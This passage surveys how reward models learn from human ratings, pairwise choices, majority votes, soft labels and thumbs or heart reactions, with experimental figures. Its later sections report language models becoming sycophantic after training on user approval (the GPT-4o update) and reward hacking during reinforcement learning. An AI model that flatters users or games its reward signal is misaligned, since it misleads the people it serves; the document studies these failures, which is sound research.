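All four differences were statistically significant. The second row shows the results of treating ratings as exact. The researchers subtracted 5 from each rating because TAMER does badly without negative feedback, but this assumes that 5 is neutral for everyone. If a generous rater never goes below 6, every movement they rate gets positive feedback. If untried actions start at 0, the agent will then keep repeating what it has already done, including its mistakes. This is a serious problem when the robot has 3,500 combinations of position and action and the rater has seen only 100 clips.

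Unchanged ratings and ratings reduced to above or below 5 finished only 0.13 points apart, so keeping the exact numbers made almost no difference as long as 5 remained the dividing line. Unchanged ratings also did slightly worse than good-or-bad labels, and ratings became more useful than labels only once the program adjusted them.

It is less clear which part of STEADY produced the improvement. The window method also adapts to each person, yet it did worst, so a moving line is not enough by itself. The researchers didn't test STEADY's labels without the weights, which would have shown how much the weights add. STEADY's lead over ratings minus 5 is more secure than its lead over the good/bad labels, because STEADY and ratings minus 5 used the same people's answers, while the good/bad labels came from different people.

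### How many classes to offer

STEADY reduces eleven points to two weighted labels. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the classes and learn a reward that predicts them. In their method, R is a clip's predicted total reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of class i. The probability that the rater chooses class i is proportional to

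e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where a larger k means less noise. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip in the exact middle gets the middle rating 62% of the time, each neighbouring rating 19% of the time and each extreme rating 0.5% of the time. Raising k to 100 increases the first figure to 96%. The program moves the boundaries to match each rater's habits, so if someone calls 10% of the clips "very good", the top class covers the 10% with the highest predicted reward. The noise level k, however, is the same for all clips.

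One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot, Cheetah, using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that when there are too many classes, people can't give each one a clear meaning. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one expert's ratings and three runs per setting.

In their experiments with simulated raters, more classes helped a robot called Walker and harmed one called Quadruped. The raters scored every clip without error, so confusion about the scale can't explain that result. The researchers suspect that the cause was the evenly spaced class boundaries they chose for the simulation.

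Part of the harm from a poorly chosen number of classes comes from the learning algorithm. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced a method called R4 that uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and reduces the squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. In simulations, R4 remained stable as the number of classes changed, while White's method got worse.

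R4 also did better with human ratings. Eight participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes and could skip clips they were unsure about. Agents trained with R4 on the participants' ratings of a hopping robot achieved an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for White's method. An appendix shows that with noisy ratings, R4's loss is smallest when a clip's rank equals its average rating. R4 can therefore recover the right order even if individual ratings often contradict it, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Like TAMER, R4 doesn't keep the spread around that average.

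A third approach converts scores into comparisons. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, assume that a larger gap between two scores is stronger evidence that the higher-scored behaviour is better. Their formula gives 94% certainty for a gap of one point on a 0-to-10 scale and 99% for a gap of five. The first figure looks too high for ordinary raters. If the changes between Yu's two sessions follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was nearly two points, and with a one-point gap the higher-scored behaviour would be the better one only about 70% of the time.

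### Agreement about translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured reliability with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Sixteen students rated 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between two translations of the same sentence.

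| Data included | Agreement on 5-point ratings | Agreement on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everything, with each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Only the less disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising a rating means subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This removes differences between raters in how generous they are and how much of the scale they use. The ratings in the last two rows are also standardised.

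The best-known figures for agreement between raters are 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites as evidence against the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge. But as with Yu's tolerance, the ranking depends on a choice made during the analysis. The two scales started out level, and ratings moved ahead only after the researchers dropped at least half of the raters, using a different cut-off for each task. Dropping disputed items instead put comparisons slightly ahead. People also agreed with themselves somewhat more on comparisons (0.51 against 0.40), although this difference was not significant.

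The 2020 review's explanation for the ratings' advantage is still reasonable. Standardising scores can remove a rater's personal habits from them, and there is no equivalent for choices. A rater may also have no sensible way to choose between two translations that differ by a few words or are bad in different ways, but can give both a 2.

The ratings were more useful for training than the comparisons. A reward model trained on ratings predicted translation quality with a correlation of 0.22, against 0.13 for one trained on comparisons, both in the right direction. Training the translation system with the ratings model raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. Training it with the comparisons model raised the score to 27.8.

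Two other results in the same study count against higher reliability as the explanation for the ratings' advantage. Ratings had a similar advantage when the feedback was simulated without errors (0.26 and 0.13). Keeping only the consistent raters nearly doubled agreement on the ratings but left the BLEU score at 28.1. The researchers had already averaged the scores across raters, which removes much of the random error, so dropping the least consistent raters could remove little more.

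### The same noise for every kind of feedback

Differences between raters complicate all of these comparisons. Metz and colleagues avoided those differences by simulating six kinds of feedback from the same true rewards, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise choices. They added noise of comparable size to each kind. For ratings, the noise had a standard deviation of 10β points, where β is the noise level. The inconsistency of Yu's raters would correspond to a β of roughly 0.13. For pairwise choices, the noise changed the underlying rewards, so it mostly reversed choices between options with similar ones.

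The best kind of feedback varied between the ten environments, even without noise, and neither ratings nor pairwise choices were best overall. In two simulated walking tasks, noise made the rewards learned from ratings and from choices considerably worse, while rewards learned from descriptions, which score groups of similar situations, were less affected. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, perhaps because it kept the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

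Adding equal noise doesn't show which question people answer more accurately. A person might be off by two points on a rating yet nearly always choose the better of two clips, or the reverse. The simulation also left out pairs with almost equal rewards. Kreutzer's raters found similar translations among the hardest to choose between, so choices would probably be noisier in practice than in this test.

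### Why the answer changes with the task

Some tasks have more degrees of quality than others. In Yu's button task, the hand-written reward was between 0.4 and 0.5 for nearly every movement towards the button and between −0.4 and −0.5 for nearly every movement away, so a good/bad label captures most of the variation. A translation can have a clumsy phrase, lack a clause or be completely unintelligible, so a finer scale can capture differences that a good/bad label would miss.

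The number of ratings per item also matters. Each of Yu's agents learned from one person, so that person's rating habits affected the reward unless STEADY corrected them, whereas the translation researchers could average several people's standardised scores for the same sentence.

The raters' circumstances can matter more than the scale. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 ratings that eBay shoppers had given to translated product titles on a five-star scale. The translation system failed to learn from them, probably because they were too unreliable. Students who were given instructions rated only 800 translations, also on a five-point scale, and their feedback worked.

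## Reward models trained on pairwise choices

In most language-model training, raters don't give ratings but choose the better of two answers. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this approach to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. The usual procedure now has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict such choices. This is usually another language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the answer's score.
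4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Both simplifications occur here. Step 2 records a binary label, however close the decision was, and step 4 uses the score as a deterministic reward. Step 3 models human error, but only the score passes on to step 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) adds that scoring each answer separately in a longer conversation amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, as TAMER does.

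### The Bradley–Terry formula

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these predictions, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

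Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula assumes a rater perceives each answer's quality with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. It also assumes that the errors follow the same distribution for every answer, so the model cannot represent an answer that is unusually hard to judge.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

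loss = −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

Here P is the predicted probability that the rater prefers A, and p is the label, which is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. Some datasets allow ties, with p = 0.5. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave that choice 12%.

### What errors reveal

If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the formula implies a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, between the two rewards. If they choose A 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39, more than three times as large. If raters never made a mistake, their choices would show only the order of the answers and not the size of the gap. Similarly, noise-free "good" labels don't show how good a behaviour is.

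*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise determine the size of rewards, while error-free comparisons may determine only their order. *Human irrationality* (2021) extends the idea to other departures from perfect choice. A robot can learn more about a person's goals from some of these than from rational behaviour, provided it models them correctly.

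The size of the difference between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if the win is above 10. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes can't show whether it is, because people prefer the win to 0 and 0 to the loss whether the win is 1 or 100. If people instead choose the win over the safe outcome 60% of the time and the safe outcome over the loss 80% of the time, the log-odds of those choices give reward gaps of 0.41 and 1.39, so the gamble isn't worth it. A language model faces a similar decision when it chooses between a cautious answer and a guess.

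The calculated sizes depend on the assumed shape of the noise. The table compares Bradley–Terry with two alternatives. In the first, errors follow a bell curve, scaled to agree with Bradley–Terry at 60%. The second is a version of Bradley–Terry in which raters also press the wrong button 10% of the time.

| Share choosing A | Bradley–Terry | Bell curve | Bradley–Terry with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
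| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.72 | impossible |

Human errors help estimate the reward gap between two options only if the error rate depends on that gap. Under a fixed consistency C, like the one in Advise, the error rate is the same whatever the gap.

Some evidence suggests that people err more on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 46 comparisons in the first group and 29 in the second.

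The theoretical advantage of noise may not appear in ordinary training, where raters typically judge each pair once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) simulated raters who compared items of known value. About 8% of choices were wrong in one version and none were in another, but the correlation between the true and learned gaps in value was 0.53 in both. The network presumably inferred the sizes of the gaps from patterns across many different items, which the proof doesn't take into account.

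### Close answers and hidden differences

An even split can also arise because raters miss something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from comparisons that are hard because the difference is difficult to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A is

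η + β × (true gap)

where β measures how much of the difference the rater notices, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. With η = 0, a true gap of 2 and a β of 0.2 lead to a 60% preference for A. So does a true gap of 0.4 that raters notice fully. Bradley–Terry training treats the two cases alike and learns a small gap for both.

If attention varies from pair to pair, the learned ranking can even be wrong. In an example adapted from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because C's fault is obvious. No set of scores fits all three percentages. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit is 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first although raters usually choose A over B. The fit ranks B first because B has more total wins: in 100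 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128.

More votes of the same kind would not correct this ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, Xing found larger inconsistencies of this type than chance would produce.

### Single labels and majority votes

Labels of 1 or 0 can still preserve how often raters prefer each response. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a randomly chosen rater has a 60% chance of choosing A. Over many such labels, about 60% favor A, and the loss is smallest when A's reward is about 0.41 higher than B's. A reward model can approximate this gap even with one label per pair, because it trains on many similar pairs.

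Majority voting changes how often each response is chosen. If five raters each have a 60% chance of preferring A, the majority picks A 68% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority choices learns a reward gap of 0.77.

| Chance that one rater prefers A | Gap from single labels | Chance that a majority of five picks A | Gap from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
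| 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 2.79 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 99.9% | 6.76 |

Voting roughly doubles the smaller gaps and exaggerates the largest slightly more. If all pairs have five raters, the order of the answers stays the same, and the distortion may do little harm when a program only has to pick the best answer. But reinforcement learning usually balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the original language model, and doubling every gap has the same effect as halving that penalty.

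The distortion also grows with the number of raters. With 101 raters, the majority picks A about 98% of the time, which gives a gap of 3.9, even though 101 separate votes would estimate the true 60% much more accurately than five would.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that majority voting is standard when several raters have judged the same pair. Its experiments used MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compared each pair of answers. For pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the preferred answer an average probability of 79%. A model trained on every rater's label gave it 67%.

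### A gap without a limit

Suppose the training data contain a single pair, labelled "A is better". The loss depends on the gap between A's reward and B's, and is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so each training step widens the gap. If the label is the fraction 0.6 instead, the loss is smallest at a gap of 0.41, and training shrinks any larger gap.

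Real reward models don't produce infinite scores, because similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gaps between scores and developers stop training after a few passes through the data. Longer training can still reduce accuracy. In *ResponseRank*, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted 74.2% of the majority choices in held-out MultiPref pairs after two passes and 70.9% after three. Gaps that keep growing on individual raters' choices could explain this drop, although overfitting has other causes too. The model's score on a separate benchmark rose slightly after the third pass.

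### HelpSteer2-Preference

Until 2024, developers had little basis for choosing between ratings and comparisons, because public datasets didn't include both for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap with a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Raters first scored two answers separately on a five-point scale, for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then picked the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

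Most pairs had three to five raters. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three raters still disagreed widely, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised a standard measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88. Agreement rose because of how the researchers selected the data, not because the raters became more consistent. The selection removed most of the close calls, where the frequency of disagreement would have shown how small the gap between the two responses was.

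Comparisons did capture some differences that the ratings missed. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer.

The researchers trained a regression model, which predicts the helpfulness rating by minimising squared error, and three kinds of Bradley–Terry model. With m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the Bradley–Terry losses for one pair were:

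- Regular: −ln σ(gap)
- Margin: −ln σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m ln σ(gap)

Here σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. The margin version requires a larger gap between the two scores for stronger preferences, and the scaled version counts a "much better" pair three times. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, measured how often each model gave the better of two answers a higher score.

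| Training | From the base model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | not applicable |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as the training uses the strength of the preferences. The 0.3-point difference between regression and the scaled version is within the margin of error, since the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point. The 1.2-point difference between the regular and scaled versions is more suggestive. When the researchers trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, using preference strength made almost no difference, and the regular version scored 52.8 on the Arena Hard benchmark while the scaled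 version scored 52.9.

The regression model's scores also had a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful. The best Bradley–Terry model reached 94.1 after the researchers extrapolated its training a little further, and its scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. None of the three Bradley–Terry losses has a finite target for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. In the scaled version, a stronger preference only makes that gap grow faster.

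The score of 94.1 was the highest on RewardBench in October 2024, but newer studies test reward models on harder benchmarks and look more closely at what to do when raters disagree.

### Soft labels and rankings

An alternative to a majority vote is a soft label, the fraction of raters who preferred A. With three votes for A and two for B, the soft label p is 0.6. Training on p gives the same average loss as training on the five votes separately, so the soft label preserves the split between raters that a majority vote discards, but adds no other information.

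Fang and colleagues trained reward models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same datasets. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would get 0.25.

| Training data | Labels | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, PPE-P | Brier score, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
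| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels improved the models' probabilities on PPE-P, a second benchmark, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. The models trained on majority labels were so overconfident that always guessing 50% would have given a better Brier score. This was also true of the soft-label model trained on HelpSteer3.

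*ResponseRank* uses agreement between raters in a different way. For each MultiPref pair, the program takes the choice of one randomly selected rater and calculates how strongly all four raters agreed. It then ranks small groups of pairs by agreement and trains the reward model to give the pairs with more agreement larger gaps. If s₁ is the gap for a pair with high agreement and s₂ the gap for a pair with low agreement, the probability of this ranking is

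e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor increases with the first pair's gap, and the second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the second pair. Their product is 0.49 when the gaps are 2 and 1, and falls to 0.22 when the same gaps are in the wrong order.

The researchers repeated each kind of training 30 times and tested the resulting models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the first benchmark. Models trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method on one rater's choices scored 52.6.

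| Additional information | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as a soft label | +0.5 |
| Average opinion of the four raters, as a soft label | −0.4 |
| Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | +0.6 |
| Ranking by agreement | +3.0 |
| Ranking by response time | −5.4 |
| Random ranking | −4.9 |

The first three changes were not statistically significant. The soft labels came from the same four raters as the ranking, so the extra votes alone can't explain the three-point gain. One possible reason is that four votes are too few to measure a percentage accurately but enough to show which of two pairs is more disputed. Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, perhaps because raters spent much of the recorded time writing justifications.

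### Reward models with a spread

A soft label can make the gap between two answers' rewards small, but a small gap could mean either that raters find the answers equally good or that half strongly prefer one and half the other. TAMER's average has the same ambiguity.

*Diverging Preferences* tests whether reward models can identify pairs of responses on which raters strongly disagree. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a pair on which raters agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 when a small gap between the two responses' rewards was counted as a sign of dispute. Training on every rater's label didn't help.

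Models that output a spread as well as an average did better. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The version in *Diverging Preferences* detected disputed pairs with scores of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted choices as accurately as Bradley–Terry. A model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. These scores are still modest, but they show that the text of two answers contains some information about whether people will disagree.

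Choices alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities the same. The *Diverging Preferences* model avoids this by fixing what counts as a tie, a slight preference and a strong one. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of exceeding the low one and a 50% chance of exceeding the high one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first chance is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

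With these labels, a model trained on MultiPref improved from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P. The labels came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger language model, so the improvement could come from that model's judgement rather than from modelling the spread. The researchers didn't include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels, which would have separated the two explanations.

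*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping several reward functions instead of one score with a spread. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then 60% of the functions should score A higher. Each function represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train a separate language model, which avoids averaging the preferences of people with different values.

### Optimising a score without its uncertainty

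An algorithm that searches for the highest score also finds answers whose scores are mistakenly high. Suppose ten answers are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If some answers tend to have larger errors than others, those answers will get the highest score more often, and a program that has only the scores can't correct for this.

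A simple correction is to subtract part of the spread. Fang and colleagues use the score

r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s

where q is a chosen quantile. At q = 0.1, this subtracts 1.28 standard deviations. An answer with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores 2.4, behind an answer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 3.4. Subtraction also works for negative scores, unlike the division in Singha's method.

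The test used 500 prompts. For each prompt, a small language model generated several answers, the reward model selected one, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the selected answer. Lower values of q led to better selections, so penalising the spread helped.

They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The soft-label, majority-label and plain Gaussian models had been about equally good at picking from a fixed set of answers. But during reinforcement learning, language models trained with the majority-label and plain Gaussian models soon began to score lower on UltraRM-13b. The researchers attribute this decline to reward hacking. The Gaussian model trained with the extra labels remained stable. So a reward model that outputs a spread doesn't prevent reward hacking if the spread is poorly determined. UltraRM-13b is itself a reward model, and people might have judged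 the answers differently.

The spread in this method describes disagreement among raters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates how uncertain the average score is because the data are limited. Its method, which also allows for differences in raters' reliability, picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, and it improved on ordinary selection in the paper's experiments. The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a thousand raters split evenly over an answer, its average score is well established but the disagreement remains. If an answer is unlike anything in the training data, its score is little more than a guess, and more comparisons would improve it.

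## Thumbs-up buttons and pass-or-fail rewards for language models

Chatbot users decide when to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas the raters who compare answers for a reward model usually follow instructions and judge whatever pairs they receive. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

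### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattery, the problems included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

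OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's explanation of the resulting sycophancy then changed slightly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May listed several changes, including the new signal, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and suggested that each "may have played a part". OpenAI said that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment.

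These accounts support the claim that the thumbs data contributed to the problem, but not that it was the only cause. OpenAI published neither the signals' weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the new signal. Even a minor signal, though, can change which answer scores higher overall. If the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.2 higher, the flattering answer wins when the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight.

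OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. The company's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. If users tend to favour flattery when they click, that bias would have raised both the model's reward in training and its score in the A/B test.

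### What a click leaves out

A thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked an answer or how much. One person clicks because the answer fixed their code, another because its tone was kind, and a third because it supported their side of an argument. A mildly satisfying answer counts as much as one that saved someone a week of work.

Differences in who clicks can also skew the ratings. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and half of them like it. If 4% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up and 1% of the dissatisfied readers press thumbs-down, the answer gets 20 thumbs up and 5 down. It appears to have 80% approval when the true figure is 50%. A developer can't correct this without knowing the two click rates, which can't be worked out from the clicks alone.

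Finally, many users can't tell whether an answer is right, because they didn't know the answer when they asked. Unlike the rater that Advise assumes, someone who asks about a drug interaction may press the button they meant to press and still approve a dangerous answer.

Collecting more clicks doesn't correct for a preference that users share. Suppose careful judges would approve of a candid answer 75% of the time and a flattering one 65%. Ordinary users like agreement, which adds 15 points to the flattering answer, so it gets 80% and outscores the candid one.

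| Clicks on each answer | Flattering answer's expected lead | Margin of error (95%) | Chance that it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | ±12 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5 points | ±3.7 points | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 5 points | ±1.2 points | almost 100% |

With 100 clicks, the candid answer still has a one-in-five chance of ranking first by luck, but with 10,000 the wrong ranking is practically certain. A reliability score based on agreement between users wouldn't help.

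### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured what happens when a company deliberately trains on users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and add a heart, which the researchers call a Love Reaction. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that answers that attract hearts make people stay.

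Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers built a dataset of a million responses, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and labelled every other response 0. Responses without feedback therefore counted as negative, although most satisfied users presumably give no feedback either. The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability of a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart rates.

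Next, they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No P[Love] | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
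| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent. The researchers assigned whole users to each version, and one user can send many prompts.

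Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. With a gap of 0.25 points, raters would be expected to prefer the original model's answer 56% of the time.

A heart doesn't record why the user gave it, so a model trained on hearts can learn unwanted habits. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on P[Love] began to say goodbye unprompted, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. P[Love] was also poor at separating factual answers from false ones, and it penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced that penalty.

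P[Love] predicts the probability that someone will add a heart to an answer, and its predictions held up on new data, so it is not a crude model of its labels. But improving those predictions would not by itself make them a better measure of the answer's quality.

### KTO and unpaired labels

Thumbs data also differ from the comparisons in the previous section in that each label belongs to a separate conversation, so there is no second answer to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

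KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, trains a language model on such labels directly, without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

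r = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability under the original. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. *SLIME* (2026) writes the loss for a single label in its simplest form:

- Good: λ_D (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- Bad: λ_U σ(β(r − z₀))

σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, β controls how quickly it levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good and bad labels. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved from the original overall. Training lowers the loss by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to z₀.

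KTO treats every label as true, which amounts to assuming C = 1. When Ethayarajh and colleagues convert comparisons into labels, they label each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad, which they acknowledge is naive. Even if both answers are excellent, they still label the rejected one bad.

The shape of the loss also discards the size of a majority. If a share p of the labels on an answer are good, z₀ is fixed and the two weights are equal, the average loss is

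p − (2p − 1) σ(β(r − z₀))

For any p above 0.5, this loss is lowest when σ is as close to 1 as possible. KTO therefore pushes an answer with 60% good labels and one with 99% in the same direction without limit, although the push is about five times stronger for the second. The split between good and bad labels affects how fast the model learns but not its target, at least until z₀ moves or training stops. P[Love] uses a logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the prediction equals the true share of good labels. The KTO researchers point out that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

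Changing the weights changes how often an answer must be labeled good to become more likely. In one test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. With that setting, the threshold is only 7% of the time.

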